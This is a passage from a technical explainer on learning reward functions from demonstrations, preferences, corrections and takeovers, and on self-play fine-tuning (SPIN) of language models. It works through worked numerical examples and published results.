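To make intermediate ranks, a program takes a weighted average of a learner trajectory and an expert trajectory and gives the mixture a target between theirs. If $k$ is 10, and a joint is at 20 degrees in the learner's trajectory and 60 in the expert's, a mixture at 30 degrees gets a target of 2.5. No agent needs to have performed the mixed trajectory. The intermediate targets are meant to make the reward rise gradually toward the expert's behavior, because the learner couldn't tell which way to move if the reward were low everywhere else.

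When imitating an expert from one trajectory, without access to the expert's actions, the two versions of the method reached 87% to 101% of the expert's score on five simulated robots. On the hardest of them, Humanoid, they reached 94% and 97%, compared with 78% for the best earlier method. The intermediate ranks were not enough for opening a door or turning a pen with a robotic hand, and the method succeeded at those tasks only after the researchers added a ranking of ten other trajectories by their true reward.

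None of these results meaningfully exceeds the expert's performance, and the theory doesn't suggest that they should. When the only ranking is expert over learner, the reward that minimizes the loss is $k(1-D^*)$, where $D^*$ is the best possible discriminator in Ho and Ermon's method, so this reward also becomes constant once the learner matches the expert. Sikchi and colleagues' guarantee limits the gap between learner and expert in both directions, so when that limit is small, the learner can't be much better than the expert either. Their method ranks the expert highest, whereas D-REX ranks behavior from the clone downward and sets no upper limit.

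### When the reward keeps rising

D-REX can outperform the demonstrator when doing the task better means doing more of something that noise reduces. The clearest example is running speed, where noise slows the robot down and the reward model therefore learns to reward speed. A robot that runs faster than the demonstrator is also better at the actual task.

Pong shows how a sign of improvement among weak players can mislead at higher skill. T-REX learned from players who mostly lost, and its reward model gave higher reward to long games without a clear winner. Among weak players, longer games indicate better play, since a 21–0 defeat ends after 21 points and a 21–20 defeat after 41. But a 21–0 victory also ends after 21 points, so game length rises with skill only until the match is even, and then falls. An agent that maximizes length therefore stops improving when it is about even with its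 opponent. D-REX's failure in Pong may have the same cause.

A target in space causes similar trouble. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran what amounts to a test of noise-based ranking with perfect labels. They added different amounts of noise to expert agents, ranked the rollouts by true reward and trained reward models on 52,326 pairs. On new pairs, the models were right 93% to 98% of the time. New agents trained on those models did badly:

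| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the rollouts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back was almost always an improvement. The reward model learned that further back is better, and the new agent moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head and beyond. In each task, the learned reward scored the bad agent above one trained on the true reward, so the problem was the reward, not the agent's training. Penalizing the agent for straying from the training data made things worse.

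This is the strongest evidence against relying on extrapolation, because false labels can't explain it. Better coverage might help. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used T-REX to teach a surgical robot to reach the points where tissue is attached. The ranked trajectories wandered randomly around the workspace, so they probably passed the target on every side. The robot did 64% and 45% better than pure imitation in two simulated tasks, and succeeded in five of seven trials on real beef muscle. The ranks came from a reward function the researchers designed, so a surgeon's own rankings might work less well.

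Noise also can't separate a demonstrator's skills from bad habits, because it disrupts both. Suppose the printer still always stops because of a paper jam, but the demonstrator now says "restart" 50% of the time, "paper jam" 40% and "reinstall" 10%. The demonstrator is right 40% of the time and random guessing only a third of the time, so noise makes the clone worse, as D-REX assumes. But full noise cuts "restart" from 50% to 33% and "paper jam" only from 40% to 33%. A reward model that compares clean answers with random ones therefore gives "restart" a reward of $\log(0.50/0.33)$, or 0.41, and "paper jam" only 0.18. An agent that maximizes this reward always says "restart" and is never right, even though the noise levels were ranked correctly.

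Differences between demonstrators can help here, since people don't all share the same habits. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator mixes actions from one optimal policy and one inferior policy, in unknown proportions. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each action, then uses the predictions to estimate how likely the action is to be optimal. The demonstrations are enough to separate the two policies but not to identify the better one, so an expert has to label at least one example. These estimates then serve as the reward for a new agent, and the method keeps updating them with the agent's own rollouts.

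Even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal, the agent did about as well as methods trained on the optimal actions alone. But the assumption is strong, because the classifier can't identify a habit as bad if all the demonstrators share it.

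## When the learner is better than the demonstrator

Automatic comparisons can also train a learner to avoid a good habit. If few demonstrators have the habit, the labels mark it as bad nearly every time the learner shows it.

### How training undoes an improvement

Suppose a company trains a language model to process expense reports, using its accountants' past work as the demonstrations. (The numbers are invented.) The accountants add up the receipts again before approving a report only 5% of the time. The model learned better bookkeeping before this training began, and it checks 50% of the time. In every other respect the two work alike. Training then goes like this:

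1. The program pairs 1,000 of the accountants' reports with 1,000 of the model's. In 475 pairs only the model checked the receipts, and in 25 only the accountant did. In the other 500 both checked or neither did.
2. The program labels the accountant's report as better in every pair, so checking loses 95% of the 500 pairs in which the two differ.
3. The reward model fits these labels and scores a checked report 2.94 below an unchecked one.
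4. The model trains on that reward. With a KL penalty of $\lambda = 2$, it now checks only 19% of its reports.
5. The program collects fresh rollouts and starts again. The model checks 10% of reports after the second round and 7% after the third.

Write $p$ for the accountants' share of checked reports and $q_t$ for the model's share after $t$ rounds. If each round penalizes drift from the latest version of the model, then

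$$\log\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round closes a fraction $1/\lambda$ of the remaining gap between the model's log-odds and the accountants'. A larger $\lambda$ slows the decline, but the model still ends up at 5%.

This problem would not show up in the usual training figures. The reward model predicts 95% of the labels correctly where the two reports differ, and the learner's reward goes up as it stops checking.

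Automatic comparisons rarely create such a lead, since they train the learner toward the demonstrator's behavior. The lead usually has to come from something else, such as pretraining or human comparisons. But human comparisons don't necessarily preserve it. Suppose people also judge 500 pairs of the model's own reports, one checked and one not, and prefer the checked one 90% of the time. When these are pooled with the 500 automatic pairs, checking wins 475 times out of 1,000, so the reward model still scores checked reports slightly lower. In the Atari experiments, the annotator's labels eventually outnumbered the automatic ones, but a developer who generates automatic pairs by the thousand and pays for each human one will tend to have more automatic labels than human ones.

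### How often the model's work is better

Researchers have compared language models' writing with human writing for years, and the results indicate how often an automatic label would have been right.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, with the posters' own short summaries as demonstrations. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons beat the poster's summary in 61% of judgments. Both this model and a 6.7-billion-parameter version wrote longer summaries than the posters did. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

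A model ten times the size of the smallest, trained only to imitate the posters, beat them 43% of the time. This figure is the most relevant one for automatic comparisons, which often start from a model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning. For this model, about two in five labels would have been wrong before any further training.

The models could surpass the posters because Stiennon and colleagues had labelers choose the better summary in each pair instead of assuming that the poster's was better. The candidates included the posters' summaries and summaries from current and earlier models, so some pairs contained a demonstration and a rollout, just as automatic comparisons do.

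Human reference texts can be weak. On a standard collection of news articles, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. A program that labeled the reference as better than the learner's output would often have been wrong, even if the learner only copied those sentences.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) compared summaries from several models with human-written ones. GPT-3's summaries won 19% of the comparisons and InstructGPT's won 35%. Those from a model fine-tuned on improved drafts won 51%, give or take 5 points.

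The best-known test for professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced with tasks from 44 occupations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, professionals from the same field compare an AI's work with that of the person who wrote the task, without knowing which is which, and rate each as better than, as good as or worse than the other. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6% of 220 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

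A tie doesn't make the human's work better, so the label "human better" is correct only in the remaining pairs. The table inverts each result in this way.

| Year | Model | Compared with | "Human better" is right at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Imitation only (Stiennon and colleagues) | Reddit posters' summaries | 57% |
| 2020 | 1.3 billion parameters, human comparisons | Reddit posters' summaries | 39% |
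| 2022 | GPT-3 (*Training Language Models with Language Feedback*) | Human summaries | 81% |
| 2022 | Fine-tuned on improved drafts | Human summaries | 49% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Gizmodo) | Professionals' work | 52% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenAI) | Professionals' work | 33% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Professionals' work | 15% |

These tests used different tasks and judges, so the rows don't form a single trend. On GDPval, a program that labeled a professional's work as better than the best model's would have been right about half the time in 2025 and about one time in seven by April 2026. Some of the other labels would have been false and some would have been arbitrary choices between equals, but the scores combine wins and ties, so they don't show how many were of each kind. The April figures may already overstate how often professionals do better, because OpenAI announced a more capable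 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, later in 2026. The announcement gives no GDPval score.

The figures are also averages, and the graders were partly judging presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. Someone who wants a model to learn an accountant's judgment might reasonably keep a demonstration that lost the comparison because of its slides.

The label can still be right when the learner is a small model, which may lose to a professional nearly every time, or when the developer uses a stronger model as the demonstrator. But "the human wins" is a bad default when training one of the best models on ordinary professional work. The human work that still beats the model's is presumably the most useful to learn from, but someone has to judge which work that is.

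### Treating rollouts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil's positive-unlabeled method assumes that a share $\eta$ of the learner's attempts succeed, rather than treating them all as bad, and estimates the loss on the failures by subtraction.

With a neural network, the subtraction can produce nonsense, and they turned this into a useful safeguard. Suppose the network finds an irrelevant giveaway like the misplaced black patch, and gives every demonstration a 99% chance of being a success and every rollout 1%. Classifying the rollouts as failures then costs an average of 0.01, and classifying the demonstrations as failures costs 4.61. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the estimated loss on the true failures is

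$$0.01 - 0.5 \times 4.61 = -2.29.$$

The true average of this loss can't be negative, so an estimate too far below zero is a sign of overfitting. When that happens, the program takes a training step in the opposite direction, which makes the network less certain. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the same network would be considered a near-perfect discriminator.

The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The learner had 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. Plain adversarial imitation was good enough for walking. The new method came close to the expert in lifting. In stacking, it scored well above adversarial imitation but below the best possible score.

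In the lifting task, the ordinary discriminator increasingly rejected unseen expert demonstrations as it trained, which means it had memorized the ones it was trained on. The new classifier kept accepting unseen demonstrations. It also classified more of the agent's rollouts as successes as the agent improved, which automatic labeling never does.

So the method helps a learner that has caught up with the demonstrator. It does much less for one that has moved ahead. Write $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ again for how often the demonstrator and the learner produce behavior $y$. The success probability that minimizes the loss is

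$$D^*(y) = \eta\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

capped at 1. This is the density ratio again, multiplied by a constant. For the expense reports, with $\eta = 0.5$, a checked report gets $0.5 \times 0.05/0.5$, or 5%, and an unchecked one gets 95%. The program has stopped assuming that every rollout is a failure, but it still recognizes success only by its resemblance to the demonstrations. Xu and Denil's demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, so their experiments gave the learner little chance to find anything better.

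This remedy needs no extra human labor, but someone has to choose $\eta$. In the lifting task, a low value made the classifier label everything a failure, a high value made it label everything a success, and 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil say the right value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. They found theirs by searching, which means training several agents and checking each one's actual performance, and they kept it fixed throughout training. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the same loss to recorded experience, sets $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout.

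### Weighting demonstrations by quality

A program could instead keep the label and give weak demonstrations less influence. Stiennon and colleagues criticize supervised fine-tuning for teaching a model to assign probability to every demonstration, including bad ones. Automatic comparisons have the same defect, since they mark a careless demonstration as preferred just as often as a careful one.

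To fix this, give each demonstration a weight $w(y)$ that reflects its estimated quality, and draw the winners in proportion to their weights. The reward model then learns

$$r(y) = \log\frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{q(y)} + c.$$

Suppose a reviewer gives the accountants' checked reports ten times the weight of the others. Checked reports then make up 34% of the winners, up from 5%, and training pulls the model toward 34%. The model still gets worse, because it started at 50%. With a weight of 19, checked reports are half the winners and the model stays where it is. If the company throws out every unchecked report, training pushes the model toward checking every report.

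Weighting can therefore make a learner better than the average demonstration if some demonstrations contain the better behavior. It does not help the learner acquire a behavior that no demonstrator showed, because there are no examples of it to weight.

A strict filter would discard most of the Reddit demonstrations. Labelers gave 23% of the posters' summaries the top overall score of 7 out of 7, so a program that kept only those would discard the other 77%. No model's summary could score higher than the ones it kept, so none of the labels would be false by that measure. But the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons earned the top score 45% of the time, so if it did equally well on the remaining posts, nearly half the pairs would still be ties.

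Grading also costs money, but a person has to grade each demonstration only once, however many rollouts it is later compared with, and the grade stays valid when the learner changes. An AI judge would be cheaper still. However, a developer who trusts an AI judge to grade demonstrations could also have it compare each demonstration with the rollout, which would correct the label directly.

Pan and colleagues' method avoids most of this grading by inferring quality from the differences between demonstrators.

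### Demonstrations as a starting belief

A demonstration that is good evidence early in training can be bad evidence later. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a method called DemPref around this idea. It uses demonstrations to form a rough estimate of what a person wants from a robot, and then has the person compare trajectories.

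Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Before seeing any demonstrations, the program treats every weight vector $w$ of length at most 1 as equally likely. After $n$ demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, its belief is

$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big),$$

where $\Phi(\xi_i)$ lists the feature totals of a demonstration, and $\beta^D$ sets how much the program trusts the demonstrator. The program then generates two trajectories chosen to rule out as many weight vectors as possible, whichever one the person prefers. It updates its belief using the Bradley-Terry model with a separate trust parameter, so it can trust a person's judgments more than their driving.

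When demonstrations set a starting belief, each one counts once, and later human comparisons can overturn that belief. Automatic labeling instead marks the same demonstration as better than every new rollout, so the demonstration's influence keeps growing without any new information. Suppose the demonstrations leave odds of 10 to 1 against checking receipts, and each human comparison favors checking by 4 to 1. Three comparisons then bring the odds to 6.4 to 1 in favor.

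#### Too many poor demonstrations

Palan and colleagues tested the method with simulated people whose true weights they knew, on three tasks: highway driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching a target with a Fetch robot arm. They repeated each setup eight times. Without a demonstration, the program needed 30 questions in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching to get as close to the true weights as it did with one demonstration and 10 questions.

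Three demonstrations helped more than one in the landing task and, at the start, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues say this is because good demonstrations are harder to produce for the robot arm. Extra demonstrations made the result worse there because the sum in the formula grows with each one, so the program becomes more certain of its estimate even when the demonstrations all err in the same direction. The person's answers then take longer to change that estimate.

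#### Letting the demonstration lose

In a variant called iterated correction, the demonstration remains an option. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the highest-ranked of the three fills the demonstration's place in the next question. A learner that can improve should treat the demonstration as the best known behavior only until the person sees something better.

Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was bad. With a bad demonstration, the ordinary version needed about 20 questions in landing and far more than 25 in driving to learn as much as the program learned from 10 with iterated correction. With a good demonstration, it needed about 15 in landing and about 20 in driving, and the improvement in landing wasn't statistically significant.

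Fifteen people also trained a real Fetch arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used one system that learned from five demonstrations alone and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions, without iterated correction. The participants significantly preferred the second system and judged that its robot did the task better. In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations never reached for the target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block.

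However, they didn't find the second system significantly easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so people waited about 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several complained about the wait. The method also depends on a short list of features that someone has chosen in advance. Fifteen answers can narrow down the weights on a handful of features, but nobody has such a list for good writing.

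*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extends DemPref. It proves that collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterward is the most informative order. The paper's method also makes the questions easier to answer. A program learning how fast a car should merge might split the possible speeds in half by asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better, but that question is useless to a person who can't tell the two speeds apart. The method accounts for this difficulty when choosing questions, and it stops asking when the expected value of another answer is less than the effort of getting it.

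Some research suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A program that ranked those people's driving above the car's would get their preferences wrong, even if they drove exactly as they meant to. Asking them would reveal the error, but collecting more examples of their driving would not.

### Corrections

A person who corrects the learner's attempt has seen it, so the resulting pair is a real comparison. In one version of this, called coactive learning, the system proposes something, the person returns a somewhat better version, and the system trains on the difference. The person only has to improve on the proposal, not produce an ideal answer.

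Corrections also tend to preserve the learner's improvements. Suppose the expense model checks the receipts but files a hotel bill under the wrong category. An accountant who would never have checked the receipts corrects the category and leaves the check in the report. Both reports in the pair then contain the check, so the comparison doesn't penalize it, and the model learns mainly from the change in category. If the same accountant had written a report from scratch, the program would have penalized the check along with the mistake.

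This works only if the person starts from the learner's attempt. Someone who deletes the attempt and writes a new one produces an ordinary demonstration, with all its incidental differences from what the learner wrote.

The person can also describe the correction and let the model make it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, people commented on a model's summaries, and the model rewrote the summaries to address the comments. The researchers selected the best of several rewrites for each summary and fine-tuned the model on the selected rewrites. With only 100 written comments, the resulting model matched human summaries, with the 51% win rate in the table above. It also beat a model fine-tuned on the original drafts 57% of the time. The researchers used the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning, but they could also have paired each rewrite with its draft.

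#### Taking over the controls

A person can correct a car's or robot's attempt by taking control. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) turns such takeovers into ranked pairs. About once a second, a program predicts the agent's path over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and shows that path on a screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over with a gamepad.

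The program records the person's action $a_h$ as better than the agent's action $a_n$. It then copies that preference to the next few predicted states, on the assumption that the agent would make the same mistake there and that the same correction would help. The agent trains on two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s)\big].$$

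The first average is over the ranked pairs, and its loss is like DPO's without a reference model. The second is over the moments when the person was in control, and its loss is ordinary behavioral cloning.

Cai and colleagues tested this with real people in a driving simulator. The table compares it with methods that use only recorded driving and with Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier takeover method. Success means reaching the destination on new roads without help.

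| Method | Steps of human driving | Total training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 20,000 | – | 0% |
| Adversarial imitation | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 14% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |

The whole session took 12 minutes. The human drivers themselves succeeded 95% of the time, so the agent was still well behind them.

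Further experiments used a trained driving agent in place of the person to test what the pairs contributed. The full method succeeded 81% of the time. Success fell to 38% when the researchers replaced the learner's rejected action with a random one, and to 36% when the agent only imitated the preferred actions in the pairs. This is good evidence that the learner's own mistake is useful as the losing half of a pair, which is also the main attraction of automatic comparisons. Removing the copying loss lowered success even further, to 4%.

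The person judged only the original situation, though, so the copied preferences are guesses. A sharp left turn may be right now and wrong half a second later. Success rose as the program extended each takeover from two predicted states to four, and then fell as it went further. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the agent and the person that contains the same tradeoff. Write $J(\pi_h)$ and $J(\pi_n)$ for the average total reward of the person and the agent. Under some assumptions,

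$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how far the copied preferences differ from real ones, $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the pairs differ from those the agent visits, and $\epsilon$ is the error that remains after training. Copying a preference further ahead reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ but increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$.

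When the learner is better than the demonstrator, the most useful property of takeovers is that the person can choose not to intervene. If the car finds a safe route that the driver would never have taken, and the driver lets it continue, the program creates no pair and the route is not penalized. Automatic labeling doesn't allow this, because it marks every rollout that enters a pair as the worse option.

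Someone has to watch the entire session, and the person was driving for 29% of it. The experiments took place in simulation, where a late takeover does no harm, and Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the right action and carries it out accurately. That assumption is fair for a driver who sees a crash coming, but less safe for an accountant reviewing a model that is now better at accounting, because the accountant may "fix" an entry that was already correct. The program would then record a false comparison, this time with a person's approval.

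## Self-play fine-tuning of language models

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) starts with a learner that is clearly worse than its demonstrator. Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that after supervised fine-tuning, a language model still gave worse answers than the ones it had trained on, and that further training to copy those answers didn't help. SPIN instead uses them as the preferred answers in automatic comparisons.

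It needs a model that has been through SFT, plus the prompts and responses from that training. A program then repeats three steps:

1. The current model writes one response to each prompt.
2. The program pairs this response with the dataset's response to the same prompt and labels the dataset's response as the winner.
3. The model trains on the pairs with a loss like DPO's. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model that wrote the losing responses.

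Ordinary DPO keeps the reference model fixed, but SPIN updates it every round, so the loss measures only how the model has changed since it generated its latest rollouts.

The name "self-play" refers to programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against themselves, but the comparison is somewhat loose. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a program can discover and win with a move that no human would play. In SPIN, the dataset's response always counts as the winner, however good the model's response is.

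### Two players, one model

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. The opponent is the current model, $\pi_t$, which writes the rollouts. The main player is a scoring function $f$ that tries to tell the dataset's responses from the opponent's. Write $y$ for a response from the dataset and $y'$ for a rollout. The main player minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

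Since $\ell(z)$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss again. Maximizing the average gap in score would be simpler, but then the main player could lower the scores of rollouts without limit. The logistic loss flattens out as the gap grows, so widening it further gains little.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyzes the simpler choice with a cap on the size of the score. The best scoring function then gives the maximum score to every response the demonstrator gives more often than the learner, and the minimum to every response the demonstrator gives less often. In the printer example, "restart" would get the top score and the other two answers would tie for the bottom, although the learner overuses "paper jam" far more than "reinstall". With the logistic loss, the scores reflect that difference.

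Next the opponent improves. It looks for the policy that scores highest under the new $f$, with a penalty for drifting from its current behavior:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big).$$

This is the usual objective for training on a reward, with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. Its solution is $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

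So far the game is adversarial imitation, with one network that scores and another that writes. SPIN merges the two by allowing only scoring functions of the form

$$f(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

Put this into the solution, and what comes out is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Training the scorer therefore already produces the opponent's best reply, and nobody has to train a second network. The whole round reduces to minimizing one loss:

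$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's response as the winner, the rollout as the loser and $\pi_t$ as the reference. Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different, mainly because DPO needs outside judgments and normally runs once. They also note that SPIN works with other convex, decreasing losses. But a programmer could build the version they ran from DPO code by changing where the pairs come from and resetting the reference model each round.

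### Where training can stop

Theorem 5.2 in the paper identifies the point at which SPIN stops changing the model. It assumes that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. If the current model matches the demonstrator, keeping its parameters unchanged minimizes the loss for any $\lambda$. Otherwise, there is some $\lambda$ for which keeping them unchanged does not minimize the loss.

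The first half holds because a matched learner's responses are as likely to win as to lose. No gap in scores can therefore bring the average loss below $\ell(0)$, the loss of a model that hasn't changed.

The second half uses the demonstrator's distribution as a candidate for the next model. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the candidate's loss starts at $\ell(0)$ and initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences between the model and the demonstrator in both directions. So for a small enough $\lambda$, the demonstrator's distribution has a lower loss than the unchanged model.

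That tells us where training can rest but not whether it gets there. Theorem 5.4 describes the path. Suppose training uses the logistic loss and finds the exact minimum, and the model is flexible enough to represent it. The best possible score is the log density ratio plus a constant, and SPIN's score is $\lambda\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

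where $p$ is the demonstrator's distribution. The expense-report model lost its habit of checking receipts according to this same rule.

Chen and colleagues read the theorem as further confirmation that SPIN converges to the demonstrator, because the rule raises the probability of responses that the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often. They also note that a smaller $\lambda$ produces a larger change, and recommend raising $\lambda$ as the model approaches the demonstrator. However, an update can move these probabilities in the right direction and still change them by too much.

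### When the ideal step is too long

The calculation that follows does not appear in their paper, although it needs nothing beyond Theorem 5.4. Define the log error of a response as $e_t(y) = \log\pi_t(y) - \log p(y)$, which is zero when the model gives the response exactly as often as the demonstrator does. Taking logarithms of the update rule gives

$$e_{t+1}(y) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,e_t(y) + c_t,$$

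where $c_t$ is the same for every response and only keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Each ideal round therefore multiplies the error by $1-1/\lambda$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda$ to be above one half.

In the printer example, the demonstrator says "restart", "reinstall" and "paper jam" 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the learner starts at 20%, 30% and 50%. The table gives the learner's percentages, in the same order, after one and two ideal rounds.

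| $\lambda$ | Error multiplied by | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 29 / 31 / 40 | 37 / 30 / 33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 44 / 29 / 27 | 58 / 25 / 17 |
| 1 | 0 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 97 / 2 / 0.2 | 1 / 12 / 87 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the learner overshoots to 94% "restart" in the first round and returns exactly to its starting point in the second, so it would alternate between the two forever. The swings grow when $\lambda$ is smaller. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the learner is further from the demonstrator after two rounds than it was before training.

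Chen and colleagues used a value of 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the fourth, according to their appendix, where the parameter is written $\beta$, as in DPO. At 0.1 the factor is −9. After an ideal first round, the printer model would give an answer other than "restart" only about once in ten million answers, and after an ideal second round it would diagnose a paper jam practically every time.

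That did not happen, because training stops far short of the ideal step. In the first round, the model trained on 50,000 pairs twice in batches of 64, or about 1,600 small updates at a very low learning rate. For long responses, the data does not fully define the ideal step. Each prompt has one dataset response and one rollout, and no long text appears on both sides, so the model could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two responses in every pair. The model that a round produces therefore depends on when the researchers stop training.

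Stopping early has much the same effect as a larger $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the ideal round would widen the log-probability gap between "restart" and "paper jam" by 28.6. If training stopped 5% of the way there, with all the log-probabilities having moved in proportion, the result would be the same model as an ideal round with $\lambda = 2$ produces.

A low $\lambda$ probably suits long texts for another reason. A pair loses most of its influence on training once $\lambda$ times the change in its log-probability gap reaches about 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap has to change by 30, which is only 0.05 per token for two responses of 300 tokens each. With $\lambda = 1$, the pair would lose most of its influence after a change of 0.005 per token, before the model had learned much from it.

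The stability of the published runs is therefore evidence for careful early stopping, and Theorem 5.4 does little to explain it.

### The experiments

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a dataset of 200,000 conversations. Chen and colleagues randomly drew 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and used only the first exchange of each conversation. Four rounds took about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, with most of that time spent on training rather than generating rollouts.

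They measured progress on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which was then a standard yardstick for open models and averaged six tests.

| Test | What it covers | Before SPIN | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science questions | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.87 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 43.73 | 49.18 | 54.90 |
| Winogrande | Resolving pronouns | 74.19 | 72.69 | 73.72 |
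| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 26.76 | 35.10 | 38.97 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing plausible continuations | 82.85 | 84.38 | 85.54 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.99 |
| Average | | 58.14 | 60.80 | 63.16 |

A gain of five points without new demonstrations is a good result, but the gain is uneven across benchmarks. More than three quarters of it comes from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and the scores on Winogrande and MMLU fell slightly. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and we shouldn't expect a model to learn new facts from being told that it wrote the worse answer. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

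The average went up by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. The shrinking gains may mean that the model was reaching its limit, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the last one. Both changes make the model change less, so the final gain of 0.19 is weak evidence that the model could not improve further.

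More SFT on the demonstrations did not produce the same improvement. Another pass over UltraChat200k lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23. In a separate run that started from the original Mistral-7B, the second and third passes of SFT together added less than a point. As noted earlier, more passes over the first round's pairs also failed to match a second round with fresh rollouts. Together, these controls are fairly good evidence that the learner's own responses contributed something the demonstrations alone could not, at least for a model that had already been trained to copy them.

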